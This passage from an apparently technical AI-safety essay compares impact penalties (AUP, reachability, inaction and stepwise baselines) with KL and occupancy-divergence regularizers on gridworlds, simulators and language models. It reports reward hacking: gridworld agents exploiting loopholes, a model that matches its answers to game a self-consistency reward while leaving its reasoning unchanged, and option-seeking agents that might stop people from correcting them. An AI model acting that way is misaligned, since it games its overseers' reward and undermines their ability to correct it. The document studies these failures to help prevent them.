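Two of the three baselines come from the no-op policy. Running it from the start of the episode produces the inaction baseline, and running it for one step from the agent's previous state produces the stepwise inaction baseline. A designer could also use the no-op policy as the reference policy of a divergence penalty. The starting-state baseline does not come from a policy, because no policy can keep a world that changes by itself exactly in its starting state.

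The two penalties can still differ when they share a default policy, because equivalence also depends on whether the comparison restarts at every step or covers the whole episode.

### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds around a conveyor belt to show how the choice of baseline can affect an agent's behavior. In Sushi, the belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, RR and AUP agents knocked the dish off, a behavior called *interference*, because leaving the sushi uneaten keeps the world closer to its starting state. With either inaction baseline, the agents left the dish alone. Unreachability caused no interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only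 because the agent can never restore the starting state in this world, so the penalty is always 1.

In the second gridworld, Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, most of the agents took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*. They did this because the vase breaks if the agent never acts, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every remaining step. The exceptions were mainly agents with undiscounted penalties on decreases. Taking the vase off is reversible, so these penalties are zero and the agent has nothing to offset. No penalty with the stepwise baseline led to offsetting, because the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, at the step where it collects the reward.

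Turner and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied AUP's design choices one at a time. Their Offset world has a similar vase, and in their Interference world a pallet is moving towards a person.

| Agent | Baseline | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, decreases only | Stepwise inaction | Passed | Passed |
| AUP | Inaction | Put the vase back | Passed |
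| RR | Inaction | Put the vase back | Passed |
| AUP | Starting state | Passed | Stopped the pallet |
| No penalty | – | Passed | Passed |

The agent without a penalty passed both tests, so the failures come from the penalties themselves.

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues define interference formally. Set the task reward to zero. If some policy then does better than the baseline policy from the initial state, the agent has an incentive to interfere. By this definition, a divergence penalty can't create an incentive to interfere with what its own reference policy would let happen. Without a task reward, the agent's total is

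$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \gamma^t D\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big) \le 0,$$

and $\pi_0$ itself achieves zero. A penalty with the starting-state baseline offers no such guarantee, since it measures distance from a condition that the no-op policy may not maintain.

### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because it resets at every step, but this also makes it miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline.

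Inaction rollouts, which led AUP to leave the off-switch alone, also fix this problem. The vase breaks during the rollout's no-ops after the drop, so the robot gets the penalty when it lets go.

But a rollout can't give the agent a reason to prevent an effect it has already set in motion. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the penalty counts all changes, and a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1.

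| | Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door and leaves it open | 1 | 1 |
| Opens the door and closes it | 2 | 0 |

The inaction column counts only the final state. With the stepwise baseline, opening the door has a penalty of 1 whatever the agent does next. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door counts as a second change. If the penalty counts only decreases, closing the door doesn't add to the penalty, but it doesn't reduce it either. Victoria Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) describes a car that accelerates towards a red light where someone is crossing. Once the car is moving, running the light is the default, so the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to brake.

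The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, although the earlier paper had favoured the stepwise version. Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable because the open door was only a means to reach the shop, whereas the rescued vase was the purpose of the task. Vika proposes handling this distinction in the task reward, by giving the reward at every step the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. Lindner and colleagues object that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and that some tasks have no state in which they are complete. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a short window and the baseline restarts with each window. The agent can then close a door it has just opened, but has no reason to reverse old changes that people have come to rely on.

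Rollouts also depend on what the agent does after the action being evaluated. Lindner and colleagues point out that if a rollout contains only no-ops after a jump, the agent can't prepare to land, so the penalty includes a fall that the agent would have avoided. They suggest rolling out the agent's current policy instead.

### A KL penalty restarts at every step

The usual KL penalty has the same structure as the stepwise baseline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines it as the divergence between the trained and reference policies' action distributions, averaged over the states that the *trained* policy reaches. If the trained policy has taken the vase off the belt, the penalty at the next step depends on what the reference policy would do from that state, even though the reference policy would probably never have taken the vase off.

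We might expect a KL divergence between whole trajectories to behave differently, but it reduces to the same sum. The probability that a policy produces a trajectory τ is

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0) \cdot \pi(a_0|s_0)\, p(s_1|s_0,a_0) \cdot \pi(a_1|s_1)\, p(s_2|s_1,a_1) \cdots$$

Both policies act in the same world, so the initial and transition probabilities cancel in the ratio $P_\pi(\tau)/P_{\pi_0}(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, and averaging over trajectories of π gives

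$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\pi_0}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big).$$

*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives this decomposition. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) proves a continuous-time version, in which each moment adds a quadratic penalty on the difference between the controlled and reference motion. According to that paper, this simple form can fail if the agent's control also changes the noise.

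If a reference policy waits with probability 0.97 and chooses each of three other actions with probability 0.01, lifting the vase off the belt adds $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ nats to the KL penalty, and each step of waiting adds 0.03. Putting the vase back adds another 4.6 nats, so the agent has no reason to do it. But closing the front door also adds 4.6 nats, whether or not there is a vase behind it. The penalty therefore discourages both kinds of offsetting, as AUP does with the stepwise baseline. Inaction rollouts have no counterpart in the KL penalty because it doesn't compare effects.

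### An occupancy divergence compares whole episodes

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the agent and a base policy, instead of the KL divergence between their action distributions. They use occupancy measures because these reflect the states an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes.

With a no-op reference policy, this kind of penalty would bring back offsetting. In a 20-step episode on the conveyor belt, a vase left alone rides the belt for 4 steps and is broken for the other 16. The robot can lift it off after 2 steps and collect a single reward of 1. It can then leave the vase off the belt, or put it back 2 steps later, after which the vase rides for 2 more steps and breaks. The table gives the share of the episode that the vase spends in each condition, ignoring discounting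 and the robot's own position. The total variation column compares these shares with those under a policy that always waits. The last column is the sum of the per-step KL from the policy that waits with probability 0.97.

| Behaviour | On belt | Off belt | Broken | Total variation | Per-step KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 nats |
| Rescue and keep | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 5.2 nats |
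| Rescue and put back | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 9.8 nats |

With total variation between occupancies as the penalty, the robot gets a return of $1 - 0.1\beta$ for rescuing the vase and putting it back, and $1 - 0.9\beta$ for rescuing it and keeping it. It therefore prefers putting the vase back to keeping it at every positive β, but above β = 10 it prefers not to rescue the vase at all. Under the per-step KL, its preference between the two rescues is reversed.

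This doesn't depend on using total variation. KL and chi-squared are infinite for both rescues if the reference policy always takes the no-op, because the vase is then never off the belt. If we move 1% of the reference policy's time from "broken" to "off belt", keeping the vase gives a KL between occupancies of 3.98 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 80. Putting it back gives 0.15 nats and about 0.8.

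This is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental result. Laidlaw and colleagues use base policies meant to suit the task. In their traffic simulator, for instance, the base policy follows a common model of human driving.

Vika's remedy works here too. If the robot's reward is the fraction of the episode that the vase spends off the belt, keeping the vase off earns $0.9 - 0.9\beta$ and putting it back earns $0.1 - 0.1\beta$, so the robot keeps it off for any β below 1.

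The inaction baseline and an occupancy divergence still aren't identical, because the baseline compares states at the same time step and an occupancy measure ignores order. Let $\rho_\pi$ be the normalized distribution of states that the agent visits, and $\rho_\varnothing$ the distribution under the no-op policy. Matching the states at each time step is one way to pair the two distributions. The optimal transport distance uses the cheapest pairing, so

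$$(1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E} \sum_t \gamma^t\, d(s_t; s'_t) \;\ge\; W_d(\rho_\pi, \rho_\varnothing).$$

The left-hand side, the average deviation from the inaction baseline, can be much larger than the right-hand side. Suppose a lamp would be on only for the first half of the episode if the agent did nothing, but the agent keeps it on only for the second half. Without discounting, the two distributions are the same, even though the lamp's state differs from the baseline at every step.

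Vika suggests a penalty that comes close to the left-hand side without having to track time during the episode. The designer picks a random number $N$, runs the agent's policy and the inaction policy for $N$ steps each, and compares the two final states. If $N = n$ has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^n$, the expected penalty is exactly the left-hand side. Computing this penalty requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout only requires a model of what happens after no-ops.

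Randomness in the world makes the choice harder. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities, because in a chaotic world any single trajectory without the agent will differ from the actual one for reasons that have little to do with the agent. Krakovna and colleagues argue for comparing specific outcomes. In their example, a person who walks into the room knocks over a vase 10% of the time, and the agent should neither interfere in those cases nor break the vase in the other 90%. An agent that stopped the person every time and broke the vase itself in a ninth of the remaining cases would leave the overall probability at 10%. The divergence between the probabilities of a broken vase with and without the agent would be zero, even though the agent had done both things wrong. But comparing specific outcomes requires the designer to hold the world's randomness fixed, and Krakovna and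 colleagues don't know how to do that outside a simulator.

### When the baseline drops out

Some impact penalties contain a baseline that has no influence on the agent. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that will learn its true reward function at some unknown later time. Until then it knows only which reward functions are plausible. With a fixed probability of learning the truth at each step, they prove that the agent behaves optimally if it maximizes

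$$\mathbb{E} \sum_i \gamma'^{\,i} \Big[ \bar R(s_i) - c\,\big( V(s_i^\varnothing) - V(s_i) \big) \Big].$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average of the plausible reward functions, $V(s)$ is the average attainable value across them, $s_i^\varnothing$ is the inaction baseline state at step $i$, γ′ is an adjusted discount factor, and $c$ depends on how soon the agent is likely to learn the truth. This looks like an impact penalty with the inaction baseline. But splitting the sum gives

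$$\mathbb{E} \sum_i \gamma'^{\,i} \big[ \bar R(s_i) + c\, V(s_i) \big] \;-\; c\, \mathbb{E} \sum_i \gamma'^{\,i}\, V(s_i^\varnothing),$$

and the second sum doesn't depend on the agent's policy. It lowers every policy's total by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best. Their result in fact allows any baseline policy, including one that smashes every vase in the house.

The baseline matters only if the penalty transforms the difference before adding it up. Suppose one action leaves an attainable value of 10 and another leaves 4. The table shows the penalty for each action, in that order, when the baseline value is 10 and when it is 2.

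| Baseline value | Signed difference | Decreases only | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |
| 2 | −8 and −2 | 0 and 0 | 8 and 2 |

With signed differences, the first action is better by 6 whatever the baseline. With truncation or an absolute value, the lower baseline removes the preference or reverses it. Both functions are never negative and are zero when the two values agree, so the penalty measures distance from the baseline instead of rewarding high attainable value. A KL penalty is already a distance of this kind. Its reference policy drops out only if it is uniform, because only then is $\ln \pi_0(a|s)$ the same for every action.

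An agent with signed differences tries to keep as many options as possible. Turner and colleagues warn that such an agent may stop people from correcting it. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues tested a version of their reward without a baseline in the Sushi gridworld. Agents with that version took the sushi in every episode, even though it meant a longer route to the goal. With a baseline that capped the credit for each future task, they never took it. When a neural network approximated the reward, agents averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it.

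The stepwise baseline doesn't drop out in general, because the agent influences the state from which each comparison starts. With long rollouts, however, signed differences nearly remove it. Let $U(s)$ be the attainable value after so many no-ops from $s$ that the world has settled, and suppose the world is deterministic. One more no-op then makes no difference to $U$, so the penalty for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is $U(s_t) - U(s_{t+1})$. Without discounting, the sum over the episode is

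$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[ U(s_t) - U(s_{t+1}) \big] = U(s_0) - U(s_T).$$

Opening the front door now adds a penalty, and closing it subtracts the same amount. Truncation removes that subtraction, and an absolute value turns it into a second penalty. Either change makes the stepwise penalty a distance, but it also stops the agent from closing the door.

Naiff and Goel describe a penalty that measures distance from the baseline but cancels earlier penalties if the agent returns to it. At each step it adds $\gamma\, d_{t+1} - d_t$, where $d_t$ is the current distance from the baseline. Over an episode that starts at the baseline, the discounted sum is $\gamma^T d_T$, so only the final state counts. With the inaction baseline, an agent would close the door, but it would also put the rescued vase back on the belt.

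### When doing nothing is dangerous

Krakovna and colleagues note that the penalty would ignore coffee spilled in the car on the winding road, where a no-op means a crash. Suppose the attainable value is 1 after a crash, 10 if the car follows the road, and 8 if it follows the road but the coffee spills.

| Baseline and penalty | Do nothing | Follow the road | Follow the road, spill coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
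| No-op, decreases only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No-op, all changes | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Follow the road, all changes | 9 | 0 | 2 |

With a no-op baseline and a penalty on all changes, crashing gets the lowest penalty, and spilling coffee gets a lower penalty than not spilling it. A baseline that follows the road ranks the three outcomes sensibly. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, the car is already moving in the initial state if the agent takes over from a human driver. They suggest that experts design a policy known to be safe, but they consider this slow and not always feasible.

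Krakovna and colleagues instead want the baseline to represent what happens by default, even if that is neither safe nor effective. They use it to filter out bad outcomes that the agent didn't cause, since those aren't its side effects. A competent baseline policy would filter out different outcomes. For example, if the baseline policy follows the road and also brakes for pedestrians, a crash that would have happened without the agent counts as the agent's impact.

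Reference policies for divergence penalties are usually competent for this reason. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) questions using a uniform policy as the default, particularly when there are many possible actions, and explores whether more sophisticated defaults help. In a comment on Vika's post, Alexander Turner (as TurnTrout) suggests something similar for AUP: a designer could train a "dumber" inaction policy and use it as the stepwise baseline, so that AUP would amount to improving on that policy. Developers of language models could describe fine-tuning with a KL penalty in much the same way.

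If the default is competent, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid whatever harm the default does. For example, if the reference driver speeds, the agent can speed without penalty. If the default is very cautious, the penalty can discourage useful actions that the default wouldn't take. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a tension between suppressing bad behaviour and permitting legitimate improvement when an agent has to stay near a safe reference.

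Even when the two penalties share a competent default, they measure distance from it differently. Suppose the reference driver follows the road with probability 0.97 and chooses each of three alternatives, including doing nothing and spilling the coffee, with probability 0.01. The KL penalty is 4.6 nats both for a driver that is certain to crash and for one that is certain to spill the coffee. With AUP's absolute differences and a baseline that always follows the road, the penalty is 9 for the crash and 2 for the spill.

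## Does limiting divergence limit impact?

Limiting divergence limits how much more impact an agent can have than its reference policy, but the limit is loose and weakens as the task gets longer. The converse is false, because an agent can have almost no impact and still diverge greatly from the reference policy.

### How much a small divergence permits

Consider one auxiliary goal in one state, and suppose that its Q-values lie between $m$ and $M$ for every action. If the agent switches from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$, the average Q-value changes by

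$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a)\big)\, Q(a) = \sum_a \big(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a)\big)\,\big(Q(a)-m\big).$$

The two sides are equal because the differences in probability add up to zero. Every $Q(a)-m$ lies between 0 and $M-m$, so the change is largest when the actions that gain probability all have the highest Q-value and those that lose it all have the lowest. The amount of probability that moves is the total variation distance (TV). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that TV is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. Therefore

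$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Q]\big| \;\le\; (M-m)\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0) \;\le\; (M-m)\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)/2}.$$

With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, attainable values can range from 0 to 250. A divergence limit of 0.02 nats then allows the average to change by up to $250 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 25$. A policy at the fork can nearly reach this bound. Raising the probability of one path from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.0201 nats, and if that path's value is 250 lower than the other's, the average falls by 25. Because of the square root, a limit a hundred times smaller still allows a tenth of the change.

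The same steps apply to the impact penalty $d$ itself. If its largest value is $d_{\max}$ and its smallest is zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[d] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[d] + d_{\max}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)/2}.$$

In the four-action example, the reference policy that waits with probability 0.97 and takes each other action with probability 0.01 has an expected scaled impact of 0.0075. With a budget of 0.02 nats, the agent's expected impact is therefore at most 0.0475. The first term matters as much as the second, because an agent with a budget of zero still breaks vases if its reference policy does. Once the divergence exceeds 2 nats, the square root exceeds 1, so the bound is larger than $d_{\max}$, which no impact can exceed anyway.

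Pinsker's inequality gives a loose upper bound on the probability of actions that the reference policy rarely takes. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, the bound allows the probability of the shortcut to rise from 0.01 to 0.11, but the true maximum is about 0.036.

### Small divergences add up

KL's strictness about rare actions is less reassuring when the agent faces the same choice many times. Suppose one of the robot's actions irreversibly breaks the vase, and the reference policy takes it with probability 0.001 at each step. Raising this to 0.011 gives a divergence of

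$$0.011 \ln\frac{0.011}{0.001} + 0.989 \ln\frac{0.989}{0.999} \approx 0.016 \text{ nats}$$

per step. Over 100 steps, the chance that the vase breaks rises from $1-0.999^{100} \approx 10\%$ to $1-0.989^{100} \approx 67\%$.

If the choice disappears once the vase is broken, the robot faces it about 61 times on average, so the 0.016 nats per choice add up to a total divergence of 1.0 nats. No policy could reach a 67% chance of breakage with much less, because the KL divergence between a 67% chance and a 10% chance is 0.97 nats. A cap of 0.02 nats on the whole episode would keep the chance of breakage to about 16%. A designer who wants to limit irreversible effects should therefore cap the total, which means allowing less divergence per step in longer tasks.

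Even a cap on total divergence doesn't limit every effect equally, because the consequences may depend on only a few of the agent's choices. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a case in language models. The model receives a reward when its final answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts, so it can increase its reward by giving the same answer every time. Changing its reasoning would add to the KL penalty at many tokens, whereas changing the answer adds to it only at the few tokens that state the answer. The penalty is therefore smaller if the model keeps its reasoning and changes only its answers to match one another.

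### Low impact at a large divergence

The four-action example also shows why the bound doesn't hold in reverse. The table uses the same reference policy as above. At λ = 1, the AUP agent always takes the detour, and the agent with a KL penalty at β = 0.2 follows the mixed policy calculated earlier.

| Agent | KL from the reference | Expected scaled impact |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the reference policy | 0 nats | 0.0075 |
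| AUP, λ = 1 | 4.61 nats | 0.05 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 2.09 nats | 0.22 |

The AUP agent diverges more than twice as much as the KL agent but has less than a quarter of the impact. A divergence limit of 3 nats would rule out the AUP agent's policy, which spares the vase, and allow the KL agent's, which breaks it 40% of the time.

A policy can diverge arbitrarily far from the reference policy and still have no impact, so no inequality can bound divergence in terms of impact. If a robot can whistle without affecting any auxiliary goal, whistling has an impact of zero. If the reference policy whistles once in a million steps, a policy that is certain to whistle at a given step has a divergence of 13.8 nats at that step. This divergence grows without limit as whistling becomes rarer under the reference policy.

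### Comparing states instead of actions

A natural response is to measure divergence between the states that the two policies reach. Comparing whole trajectories isn't enough, because their KL divergence reduces to the sum of the per-step action divergences. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that this equivalence holds for an undiscounted sum. A vase that falls and breaks therefore adds nothing to the trajectory divergence beyond what the actions contribute.

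To compare only states, we have to discard the rest of the trajectory. Let $X$ be anything that the trajectory determines, such as the final state. The chain rule for KL splits the divergence into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi\|P_{\pi_0}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(X) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trajectory given } X)\big] \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(X),$$

where each term on the right compares the two policies. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses this decomposition for language models, grouping outputs by the state they lead to. Comparing states therefore never gives a larger KL than comparing actions.

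The same holds for occupancy measures. Suppose we stop each policy at a random step $T$, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$, and record everything up to then. Step $t$ is part of the record with probability $\gamma^t$, so the KL between the two records is the discounted sum of the action divergences. If we now discard everything except the last state and action, what remains is the normalized occupancy measure $\rho$. Hence

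$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_{\pi_0}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\|\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big).$$

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal when a language model writes text one token at a time. Each state is all the text so far, so the last state contains the whole record.

This seems at first to conflict with another of their theorems, that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They construct a world for each f-divergence and each way of scaling it. In the relevant part of this world, the agent nearly always starts in a good state and can move permanently to a bad one. The proxy reward, which the agent optimizes, ranks the bad state above the good one. At a discount factor of 0.99, suppose the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 0.01 at each step, and the new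 policy with probability 0.02. The discounted share of time in the good state then falls from a half to a third, but the divergence averages only 0.0013 nats per step.

The theorem depends on this averaging. Without it, the discounted total is 0.13 nats, which by the inequality above limits how far the agent's occupancy can drift. The theorem shows that no penalty on the average divergence per step works for every horizon.

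Comparing states is thus the more permissive constraint, at least with KL. Its advantage is that it ignores changes in action that don't affect where the agent ends up, so a designer can set a weight high enough to keep the agent out of unfamiliar states without also penalizing every harmless change in how it acts.

### Why use chi-squared?

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, for which they prove a guarantee. The main step is a bound on the change in the average of any function $g$ of states and actions. Since the probabilities under both policies add up to 1, we can subtract the reference policy's average $\bar g$ from $g$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

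$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_0}}[g]\big| = \Big|\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_0}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\rho_\pi}{\rho_{\pi_0}}-1\Big)(g-\bar g)\Big]\Big| \le \sigma_0(g)\sqrt{\chi^2(\rho_\pi\|\rho_{\pi_0})},$$

where $\sigma_0(g)$ is the standard deviation of $g$ under the reference policy. The standard deviation replaces the range in the earlier bound.

Suppose $g$ is an attainable value that equals 250 with the vase intact and 0 with it broken, and the vase is broken in 0.1% of the states the reference policy visits. The standard deviation of $g$ is 7.9. A chi-squared budget of 0.02 lets the average of $g$ fall by at most 1.1, while a KL budget of 0.02 nats lets it fall by up to 2.9. Chi-squared is stricter here because it divides the squared change in probability by the original probability, which is small for the states where the vase is broken.

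For their guarantee, Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy reward $\tilde R$ has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If $J$ is the average reward under a policy and $\sigma$ the standard deviation under the reference policy, then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\rho_\pi\|\rho_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

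If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved. The agent must stay among states and actions the reference policy sometimes visits, since the correlation doesn't cover the others. The paper also constructs worlds in which the right-hand side can't be positive, even though a better policy exists.

### Tests of occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in five environments where optimizing the proxy reward leads to bad behaviour:

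- **Traffic.** The proxy is the average speed of all cars, and the true reward is based on commute times. Without a penalty, the controlled car stops on the on-ramp, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars behind it never get through.
- **Pandemic.** The agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- **Glucose.** The agent gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health.
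- **Tomatoes.** In a gridworld, the agent earns reward for watered tomatoes, but when it stands in a sprinkler, all of them appear to be watered.
- **Chatbot.** A reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy for one with 8 billion.

Action divergence can miss a large effect. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy has similar action probabilities, but it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

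Researchers can't calculate occupancy divergences directly in such environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. They estimated the probability ratios from its output. They trained five agents for each penalty and weight. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better.

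| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| State occupancy χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
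| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| *Reference policy itself* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |

In the pandemic and glucose simulators, an action penalty strong enough to prevent the bad behaviour also prevented any real improvement on the reference policy. Occupancy penalties prevented the bad behaviour and still allowed real improvement. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less, except in the tomato gridworld. For the chatbot, action and occupancy divergences are the same, and chi-squared's main advantage was consistency. The five chatbots trained with chi-squared each won 52% to 54% of comparisons with the reference model, while those trained with KL won 12% to 54%.

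The results measure true reward rather than side effects, and they depend on choosing the weight well. In the tomato gridworld, state-action chi-squared scored 9.04 at a weight of 0.0025 but 0.60 at 0.001, worse than with no penalty. In the glucose simulator, a weight five times the best one scored −113, worse than the reference policy. The researchers found the best weights by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do.

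In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) repeated the test in these five environments. Their agent maximizes its worst-case reward over all reward functions that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. It had better worst-case returns than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and comparable true rewards. They also found that agents trained with the original method still visited some states that the reference policy never visits, where the penalty should be infinite. The discriminator was trained too little to recognize these states, and training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the visits. An occupancy penalty can therefore be weakest in unfamiliar states, where it is most needed.

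### When no weight works

A penalty can also fail even when the divergence is estimated well. Opryshko and colleagues asked whether an occupancy penalty could, in principle, select the intended behaviour. For each of four gridworlds, they trained a safe policy in a version without the loophole and froze it as the reference. They then trained an intended policy on the true reward and a hacking policy on the observed reward.

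Let $J$ be a policy's observed return and $D$ its divergence from the frozen policy, with subscripts $F$, $I$ and $H$ for the frozen, intended and hacking policies. A weight β ranks the intended policy first if

$$J_I - \beta D_I > J_F \quad\text{and}\quad J_I - \beta D_I > J_H - \beta D_H.$$

In the usual case, the hacking policy has the higher observed return. If it is no further from the reference than the intended policy, no β works. If it is further away, β must satisfy

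$$\frac{J_H-J_I}{D_H-D_I} < \beta < \frac{J_I-J_F}{D_I}.$$

Such a β exists only if the intended policy gains more observed reward per unit of divergence than the hacking policy does. The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which some positive weight worked. Opryshko and colleagues made the trained policies random in two ways. Softmax makes actions with higher Q-values more likely, while ε-greedy takes a random action 5% of the time and the best action otherwise.

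| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, diamonds are worth 1 per step, and flipping a switch raises the observed reward for rocks from −1 to 10. No weight worked in any run.

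Different reference policies may explain why the tomato results seem inconsistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' success in a similar gridworld. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward, with a 10% chance of a random action, so it was already close to the intended behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues' frozen policy was trained only in the version without the loophole and transferred imperfectly to the version with it. Their test also ranks only three policies. An agent trained with a penalty that fails this test might still find a fourth policy that is safe and better than the reference, though not the intended one.

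The same condition explains why a suitable λ makes the detour the preferred action in the four-action example but no β does. The detour and the shortcut are equally far from the reference policy in nats, but the detour earns a reward of 16 per unit of impact and the shortcut earns 2.5. The distance needs to put harmful behaviour further away than useful behaviour, and neither KL nor an occupancy divergence is designed to do this.

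### Distances between words

An optimal transport distance lets the designer decide what counts as far away. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* tests one on language models. It measures how far apart two tokens are by the distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the reference model. Replacing "cat" with "kitten" therefore adds less to the penalty than replacing it with "table".

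The experiments trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to summarize posts and to hold conversations. GPT-4 judged the transport-regularized model better than the KL-regularized one in 61% of summaries and 62% of dialogues. Against the same KL-regularized model, chi-squared won 54% of summaries and 34% of dialogues, and total variation won 5% and 38%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the transport penalty's win rate on summaries fell to 53%. The transport penalty added about 2.5% to the time per training step.

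These results concern text quality, so they don't show that the penalty limits impact. The KL and transport penalties also had a correlation of 0.92 during training. For a model that acts through commands, similarity of meaning could even be the wrong transport cost. Two file names may have similar embeddings although deleting one file is harmless and deleting the other is a disaster. AUP's transport cost would distinguish the two deletions if an auxiliary goal depended on the second file.

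### When the reference policy is an imitation

The bounds so far measure distance from the reference policy itself. In practice, that policy is often a model trained to imitate people, and the designer trusts the people rather than the model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to such a model gives much less protection than it seems to.

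One problem is that KL divergence can be small in one direction and infinite in the other. Suppose a trusted driver never runs a red light, and an imitator with limited data gives running one a probability of 0.01. The KL divergence of the driver from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, and training an imitator makes this quantity small. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the driver.

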